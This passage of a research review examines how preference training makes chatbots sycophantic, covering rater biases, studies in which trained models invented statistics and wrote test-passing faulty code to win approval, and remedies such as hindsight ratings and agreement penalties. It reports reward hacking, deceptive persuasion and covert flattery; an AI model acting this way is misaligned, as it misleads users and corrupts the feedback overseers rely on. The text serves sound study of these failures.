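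The preferences that a dataset reveals also depend on how its answers differ. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and varied in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with deliberately different values, so the answers varied more in subject matter. Raters there penalised references to environmental sustainability by 34 points, although three-quarters of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that raters disliked sustainability advice users hadn't asked for. One user wanted stylish formal outfits and got advice about renting clothes to protect the environment. A reward model trained on these ratings could penalise mentions of sustainability even when a user asks about it.

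People also disagreed about lists more than about any other feature in Community Alignment. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent of its annotators preferred paragraphs. A chatbot that always writes lists would please most people and regularly annoy the rest, but it would not be exploiting them, because they can see the layout and ask for something else.

These features explain only part of people's choices. On average they achieved 67 per cent of a reward model's improvement over chance, but only 30 per cent in HH-RLHF. The underlying difficulty, as Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) explain in *From Weights to Words*, is that two answers differ in many ways at once, so a single choice doesn't show which difference mattered. Their method produced 15 named dimensions for chatbot answers, but these captured only 6 per cent of the variation between answers, compared with 14 to 17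 per cent for films, wines and moral dilemmas.

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a language model propose principles that might explain each choice, such as preferring the more polite answer. In a comparison by Movva and colleagues, this method found broader principles but missed Arena voters' preference for headings and lists. Different methods can therefore give different impressions of what the same raters like.

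### Confidence without correctness

A confident answer can do more harm than a badly formatted one because it may stop a rater from looking for mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had people judge answers that varied in assertiveness. People preferred the more assertive answers, and the tone also affected which errors they marked. They gave too little weight to factual accuracy in their overall ratings. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive.

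Wen and colleagues tested whether training could raise approval without improving the answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with relevant experience, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

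For the reading questions, the researchers trained the model with two reward models, one based on judgements of similar arguments and the other on Arena votes. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly wrote simple tests. The table compares people's judgements before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs approved |
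| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the first reward model, people did worse than chance. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and defended wrong answers more consistently. Its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote.

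Later work casts doubt on how well this represents ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model being trained could therefore seldom work out the right answer. The reward models didn't see the passages at all, so they could judge only how persuasive an argument sounded.

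They repeated the version based on Arena votes with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and supplied the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they used the newer model without the full passages, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the human study or the other two versions. Wen's team defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation, but the original paper does not mention it.

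The human results still show that persuasive arguments can fool experienced people who are trying to be accurate, but they are no longer evidence that normal RLHF produces such arguments. Chandna and colleagues nonetheless consider the general risk plausible, and note that optimising for users' feedback has already caused models in commercial use to mislead people.

Vagueness can also protect an answer from criticism. A claim that "many experts believe" something is hard to disprove because it doesn't name the experts. In an experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80 per cent. On political questions, it also increased weasel words by about 10 per cent and empty rhetoric by about 6 per cent.

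### A sign of competence or a shortcut

Confident tone belongs to neither group in prediction 6. It may be a social cue. If confident people in past societies usually knew more or had higher standing, deferring to them would often have helped. Or it may be a mental shortcut that hurried raters use.

The shortcut explanation implies that the preference for confidence should shrink when raters have more time and a reliable source to consult. Experts should also rely less on confidence in their own field, where they can judge the claims directly. If raters are instead deferring to apparent status, extra time should make less difference, and the preference should depend more on who seems to be speaking. Comparing experts with non-experts is a weaker test than varying the time available, because experts may also see less reason to defer.

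Existing evidence slightly favours the shortcut. Raters who had to justify their choices rejected jargon, a common way of sounding knowledgeable, and expert judges disliked vagueness more than reward models did. But raters could also have rejected jargon simply because it makes text harder to read. The people in Wen's reading task used their full three minutes and were still misled, so effort alone didn't protect them. That fits either explanation, since three minutes may have been too short to check a long passage.

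The datasets are also inconclusive. Raters in HH-RLHF penalised uncertainty, but the uncertainty feature included failing to answer, which people can dislike whatever the tone. A better experiment would present the same true and false claims in confident and hesitant versions, and vary the time allowed, access to a reference work and the apparent status of the speaker.

### The verdict on prediction 6

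Prediction 6 remains undecided, because no study has made the comparison it requires for all five cues: agreement, attention, praise, length and formatting.

Bharadwaj and colleagues provide a rough substitute, since we can compare the choices in their training data with those of raters who had to give reasons. For both length and sycophancy, the correlation with people's choices was about the same in the two settings, so there is no sign of a larger gap for sycophancy, the social cue. Lists were even more popular with the raters who gave reasons. Jargon, which belongs to neither group, showed the largest measured change. The raters who gave reasons were more careful than usual, but they did not learn how the answers would affect anyone later.

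Other evidence is mixed. The preference for lists survives careful judgement, while Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots lost some of their lead in engagement within a month. Both results fit the prediction. But the public reward models overvalued length by 26 points compared with people and did not overvalue sycophancy. Training with those models would probably exploit length more than sycophancy, though through an error that evolutionary theory doesn't claim to predict.

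Social cues do not seem to produce the largest preferences. The preference for lists over prose in Community Alignment was 48 points, well above any effect of agreement found in the same datasets.

### A simpler rule

Perhaps we don't need evolution to rank the cues. A simple rule could be that models exploit whatever is easy to produce and hard to check. This rule covers agreement with a false belief, invented statistics and vague claims. Unlike the evolutionary ranking, it also covers programs that pass only the tests a rater is likely to write.

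Chandna and colleagues' experiment gives the rule limited support. Accuracy improved greatly once the reward model could compare the argument with the passage, but the model being trained also received the full passage and could now find the right answer.

The evolutionary ranking already includes much of this rule, since two of its four questions are whether a model can produce a cue freely and whether people have a defence against it. Evolutionary reasoning mainly adds the question of whether giving the cue once took effort or carried risk, and so far no result depends on the answer.

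The plain rule doesn't identify what people like. For example, a chatbot can easily add a remark about sustainability that few users would check, but the raters in Community Alignment disliked such remarks. Evolutionary theory could help by suggesting which cues will appeal to people before anyone collects ratings. Supporters of the plain rule also need to define "hard to check" in advance, perhaps by measuring how often raters catch a false claim within a fixed time.

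The two approaches make different predictions when cues are equally easy to produce and equally hard to check, as might be true of siding with a user in a quarrel and confidently stating an obscure fact. If raters missed unfair support and false facts equally often, the plain rule would predict that both cues are exploited equally, while the evolutionary ranking would predict that support is exploited more. Until someone runs that comparison, the plain rule is the better guide because it explains more of the known cases with fewer assumptions.

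## Changing how feedback is collected and used

A developer who believed the six predictions would trust some ratings more than others. She could keep relying on quick ratings of a spreadsheet formula and spend her money on better feedback about conversations on poems, quarrels and loneliness. First impressions are most likely to mislead in those conversations, as they did with the relationship-seeking chatbots whose lead shrank within a month. She could ask people to rate these conversations later, ask someone other than the user, or find out what happened afterwards. She could also correct the reward or give the finished model new instructions. Researchers have tried most of these remedies, but usually with language models in place of human raters.

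### Asking later

Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. A chatbot can therefore earn a higher rating by making the user too optimistic. Liang and colleagues, in whose study shoppers lowered their ratings after learning what they had bought, tried to remove this incentive without waiting for real purchases. In their procedure, a simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome independently of what the chatbot claimed, and a judge rates the conversation only after seeing that outcome.

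The researchers scored each decision by its value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable item scored −1. Buying a suitable item scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying £800 when £600 would have been enough scored 0.75. During training on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero. Training on hindsight ratings raised both. In the later trial with real shoppers, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.16 and the one trained on hindsight ratings averaged 0.43.

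The procedure needs no human judges, and the researchers used it to generate 11,000 comparisons for each of three settings: shopping, restaurants and university courses. But in all three, a table of facts determined whether the customer had chosen well. There is no such table for whether a woman should have apologised to her sister, so a simulated outcome would be little more than the simulating model's opinion. Hindsight training on the shopping comparisons alone also made the model more truthful on general tests, but it reduced sycophancy only slightly. On a sycophancy test where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the one trained with hindsight 0.667.

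### Asking somebody else

If users rate compliments more highly than onlookers do, a developer could have an onlooker rate each answer too, and reward only answers that both like. This would roughly double the cost of rating and require strangers to read private conversations. It would also fail whenever the onlooker shared the user's mistaken belief.

Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, instead had a model imagine how other people would judge its advice. The model first reads a request for advice and lists the people whom the user's conduct might affect. When a busy researcher asked whether he could let AI write his conference reviews, it listed ten people and kept three: the papers' authors, the conference's area chair and the researcher's partner. The model in training then drafts several answers, some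 from these people's points of view, because otherwise nearly all the drafts might side with the user. A second copy of the model, which stays unchanged during training, judges whether the user and each of the others could accept each draft's position. Drafts that everyone accepts become the preferred answers, and drafts that anyone vetoes become the rejected ones.

| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
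| Approves of a stated plan to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Sides with a Reddit user whom the community judged wrong | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Clears both people when each tells their side of a quarrel | 62.9% | 26.6% |
| Distance from humans' approval rate on general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |

The fourth test is evidence that the models did not do well on the first three by condemning everybody, since a model that always condemned would have moved away from the human rate. As a side effect of the training, models sometimes answered as if they were a person in the quarrel and described their own hurt feelings. The researchers needed another round of training to stop this.

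The experiment supports asking the judge how an answer would affect people outside the conversation. It does not test the separate idea that people judge flattery more soberly when it is meant for somebody else, because no human onlooker took part.

### Measuring what happens afterwards

Anderson and colleagues use a case like the following to explain why developers should reward outcomes. A user asks a chatbot every few days whether a vague message means that someone likes her. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer each time, but hearing it for weeks can keep her from facing the truth, and ratings of single answers would not penalise that harm.

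The paper proposes three ways to improve how feedback is collected and used, each requiring more resources than the last, but tests none of them. The first is to score each answer for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. Before using these scores, researchers would have to check that the features predict how people fare. The second is to train a model to predict, partway through a conversation, how it will turn out. The third is to follow people over time and reward whole conversations that ended in less regret or greater clarity.

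Rewarding a model for inviting other perspectives could recreate the problem it is meant to solve. The model could add "How might she see it?" to an answer that otherwise takes the user's side. The question would then be another cue that earns reward without benefiting the user.

### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose leaving the ratings alone and subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. In the notation used earlier, *s* is the optimisation pressure, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{s\,r}$ among agreeing answers and corrections. The smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement is

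$$\text{penalty} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{s}\,\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the example where every agreeing answer scored 0.5 higher than every correction, the penalty is exactly 0.5. With that penalty, agreement stays at 30 per cent instead of rising to 54 per cent at strength 2. In the example that mixed mild flattery with a little grovelling, corrections had the higher average reward, so a developer who compared only averages would see no need for a penalty. But the formula gives a penalty of 0.44 at strength 2, because strong optimisation favours the mild flattery.

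Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this penalty changes the result of ordinary training the least. But it does not reduce existing agreement, so applying it only in the last stage would preserve any sycophancy that earlier stages had produced. Yang and colleagues found that, for each model they studied, the four most sycophantic datasets were all used in supervised fine-tuning, which also uses far more data than preference training. They therefore recommend choosing data carefully at every stage.

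The guarantee also assumes that the developer can tell which users are mistaken and which answers agree with them. An answer can support a false belief by omission, and a strongly optimised model may find agreeing answers that the detector misses. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single one, which prevents an increase in sycophancy only on average. They did not test the penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score when choosing the best of several answers.

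### Changing the comparisons

Developers can also relabel or remove the comparisons that teach a model to agree. Relabelling can have a large effect, as Blank and colleagues found when they swapped the labels on their pairs. But the swap also taught OLMo 3 to imitate the weaker of two models, so it is a poor remedy. Removing biased data can fail if borderline cases remain, as happened in Williams and colleagues' counselling simulation.

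*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes another method, which needs no raters. Researchers ask a model a plain question and record its answer, then train it to give the same answer when the user says they prefer a wrong one. The recorded answers have to come from the current model, because an older model's answers would also teach its weaker abilities and outdated standards. The method suits questions where the user's opinion should make no difference, but it is much less suitable for advice about a marriage, where the user's feelings are part of the question.

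### Telling the model to disagree

Adding an instruction to a finished model takes almost no work. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that with one added sentence, Google's Gemini models challenged users seeking ego validation in nearly 100 per cent of answers, up from 57 per cent, and the average severity of sycophancy fell by 61 per cent. However, a model that challenged every user would also score 100 per cent, so the challenge rate doesn't measure whether the model still agrees with people who are right.

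Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models factual questions along with a suggested answer, which came either from the user or from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. Half the suggestions corrected a mistake the model had made. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21 against 78 per cent), but it also adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion much less often (27 against 98 per cent). Instructions against sycophancy mentioned only the user, but they also made models less likely to adopt the trustworthy source's suggestions, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 in the commercial models).

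Another of their experiments suggests why. They told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief swayed the answers about equally in both cases, so the models do not seem to have agreed just to please the user. If a model defers because it gives too much weight to any claim in the prompt, telling it to stop deferring may make it discount good evidence too.

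The wording of an instruction can affect how well it reduces sycophancy. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found that telling six models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Asking them to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero, and the models still responded to real evidence.

### Replacing human raters with AI

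Shapira and colleagues think their analysis of the agreement penalty supports using feedback from written rules or AI oversight, which would avoid inheriting annotators' biases. But AI judges can have the same biases or worse ones. The commercial models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges favoured sycophantic answers far more often than people did. Training on a language model's immediate ratings also taught Liang and colleagues' chatbot to mislead shoppers.

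That same judge rewarded honest answers once it could see how the purchase had turned out. Similarly, the models in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiment simulated the onlookers that helped reduce their own sycophancy. A model that takes the user's side when it gives advice can still predict, when asked, that the user's sister would object. A judge's information and the question it answers may therefore matter more than whether it is human. It is unclear why AI judges favor agreement. They may have learned this preference from earlier human ratings, but the people in Bharadwaj's study did not share it.

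### When one cue replaces another

Chase-away selection suggests a problem with all these remedies, because a model rewarded for pleasing people may respond to a penalty on open agreement by agreeing more subtly.

The reward formula shows how this could happen. Take an invented example in which 20 per cent of a model's answers openly endorse a false belief, 10 per cent support it selectively by leaving out the evidence against it, and the rest correct it. Their rewards are 0.5, 0.4 and 0. At strength 4, training raises open endorsement to 55 per cent and selective answers to 19 per cent. If a detector catches only open endorsement and subtracts 0.5 from its reward, the same training leaves open endorsement at 14 per cent and selective answers at 36 per cent. The penalty still helps, because half the answers are corrections instead of about a quarter, but the remaining sycophancy is mostly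 the kind that users find harder to notice.

Similarly, in simulation, Williams and colleagues' booking model switched from lying to dissuading users once the researchers filtered its training data. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) also found a similar pattern in a formal model of a perfectly rational user who talks to a chatbot that favours whatever supports her beliefs. In the model, forcing the chatbot to state only facts makes her less likely to become confident in a delusion, but does not prevent it, since the chatbot can still choose which facts to mention. The Decoder reports that users who know about sycophancy are also safer but remain vulnerable, especially to true statements selected to support their view.

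*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) reaches a related conclusion without assuming any reward for agreement. It analyses a company that wants its model to look reliable to users who sometimes check the answers. If users mostly check answers that surprise them, and the company advertises high enough reliability, the model looks most reliable when it stays close to what they already believe. If they check all answers equally, it looks most reliable when it sounds bolder than its evidence justifies, because a truly reliable source would be bolder.

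All this evidence comes from mathematical models or simulated users. To show that the same thing happens with people, researchers would need to run several rounds of training, collecting new human ratings and measuring the same broad set of cues after each round. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, it restored an earlier model instead of training the new one against flattery, so the withdrawal doesn't test this.

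### Correcting too much

Training a model to resist sycophancy can also teach it to distrust users who are right, though this isn't inevitable. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested this on 1,000 questions that models had answered incorrectly. The user then suggested the right answer but admitted to being unsure. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting sycophancy accepted only 27 to 47 per cent of these corrections. Models trained with the paper's own method, which uses reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, accepted 65 to 80 per cent and still resisted false suggestions.

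Tone is harder to get right because there is no correct answer for how warm a reply should be. Anderson and colleagues note that users complain both when a chatbot is too affirming and when it becomes cold. They propose an optional mode in which users choose among a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks along with them, and a coach that challenges them. When the model disagrees, it should briefly explain why in terms of the user's goals or the evidence, and the user can overrule it. This addresses much of the concern about paternalism, although Anderson and colleagues admit that default settings and labels still steer people.

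Letting users choose a setting helps less when they don't know what each one does. Someone who picks the gentlest setting may want comfort and know that the answers offer only that, or may believe that the gentlest answers are also the most accurate. Developers could tell users how each setting affects accuracy and later satisfaction, then let them decide. Developers could also test whether each remedy goes too far, making the chatbot argue with users who are right, criticise plans that deserve praise or lecture people who want sympathy and have no false belief to correct.
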